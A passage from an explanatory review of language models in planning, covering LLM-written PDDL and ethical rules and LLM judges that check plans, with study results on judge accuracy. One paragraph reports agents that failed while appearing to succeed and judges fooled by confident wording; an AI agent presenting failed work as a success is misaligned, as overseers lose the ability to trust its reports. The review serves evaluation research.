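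Language models can also write the planning task and leave the search to a planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested this on four sets of tasks from PlanBench, an easier collection. With GPT-5.4, the method solved every task in three sets and over 90% in the fourth, much better than the same model planning alone. With Gemini 3 Flash, both approaches solved about 97%. A top-k planner could replace the ordinary one in such a system and restore the cost guarantee, if the language model described the task correctly.

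### When a language model writes the criteria

A language model can also help to write the test. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), a follow-up study of LLM-Modulo, used GPT-4 Turbo to program the critics for several scheduling and travel problems. After small corrections, mostly to syntax and function calls, these worked as well as the existing critics. However, such problems have fairly clear constraints, such as the rule that two meetings must not overlap.

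Ethical principles leave more room for interpretation, so in the Principles2Plan prototype by Zhong and colleagues, a language model only drafts the rules and the code, and the user reviews both. To help the user, the language model gives a reason for each rule, and the prototype shows the new plan next to the one the planner would have found without the rules.

This comparison can reveal a rule that has no effect or an absurd effect. But a rule that matters only in rare situations may look fine in the example and fail later. To check the code, users also need to understand planning and PDDL, which most experts in elderly care or firefighting don't. Zhong and colleagues report no experiment with users. In the earlier evaluation, the generated rules had an average similarity of 0.82 to reference rules, but this score compares the meaning of sentences only roughly, so two rules can score as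 very similar and still differ in an important exception.

Even when a rule is accurate, someone must choose how to enforce it, for example with a penalty or as a prohibition. In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) gave a patrolling robot the rule that it should not enter a space where somebody is standing. If breaking the rule carries a penalty, the robot avoids people in one layout when the penalty is above 4, but in another only when it is above 8. With a penalty of 6, it would follow the rule in the first layout and break it in the second. If the rule is a prohibition, the robot never enters an occupied space, even if this makes its patrol much longer.

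A badly written rule affects every plan in the same way, so testing 1,777 plans with it gives no more protection than testing one. However, a person only has to find and correct the mistake once. More rules mean more chances for a mistake. If each of ten rules independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong.

### When a language model judges the plans

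Instead of writing a test, a language model can read each plan and judge it directly. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on PlanBench tasks. The only criterion was whether a plan was valid. In one version, the language model answered directly. In the other, it translated the plan and the goal into a formal model, which a separate program checked.

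| | Correct verdicts | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, formal model | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5, direct | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5, formal model | 95.9% | 6.9% |

The share of correct verdicts excludes cases that produced no usable verdict. Checking a formal model did worse because the translation into that model could be wrong. Some of GPT-5's translations passed the check but didn't reflect what the plan was meant to do. If the task is already written in a formal language, a validator can check the plan, so neither approach is needed.

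These figures imply that GPT-5 wrongly accepted about 0.5% of invalid plans when it answered directly. That error rate is excellent for a single verdict, but if the errors were independent, GPT-5 would probably accept at least one invalid plan in a list containing about 140 of them.

Judges do much worse when they have to assess what an agent did in a realistic environment:

- In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), on household tasks, DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right when it reported an error but found only 62–68% of the errors. The best combination of judge and planner found 90%.
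- In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of attempts to carry out tasks on a phone.
- *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked at agents that failed but appeared to have succeeded. Given one such failure and one real success, five judges ranked the failure as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

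Giving a judge the full specification of the task didn't help, so missing information doesn't explain the last result. The judges gave too much weight to confident wording and long sequences of actions. A plan with many sensible-looking steps could mislead them in the same way.

None of these studies measured moral judgments about plans from a top-k planner, so their error rates don't directly apply to those judgments. But they show that a judge's accuracy on formal puzzles poorly predicts its accuracy on other tasks.

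A study of a clinical agent provides some evidence for using two different tests. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted known errors into the agent's correct sequences of actions, producing 416 faulty sequences. Six LLM judges that were given only the final answer couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, yet they flagged 56% of the correct sequences. They did much better when they were also given all the actions and the responses from the medical records system. Together with a rule-based checker that had access to the full record, they detected 97% of the errors. Missing 3% is still too many for a long list of plans, since at least one of 23 bad plans would probably pass if the misses were independent.

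Using the same language model as both agent and judge is less promising. *VReAct* (2026) found that such judges had the same blind spots as the agent and were least reliable where the agent was also least reliable. The paper suggests using a stronger model as the judge, or limiting the judge to questions for which a conventional program supplies the evidence. It also recommends running a judge during development and turning each mistake it repeatedly catches into a fixed check, so that the judge decides only the cases that nobody has managed to express as a rule.
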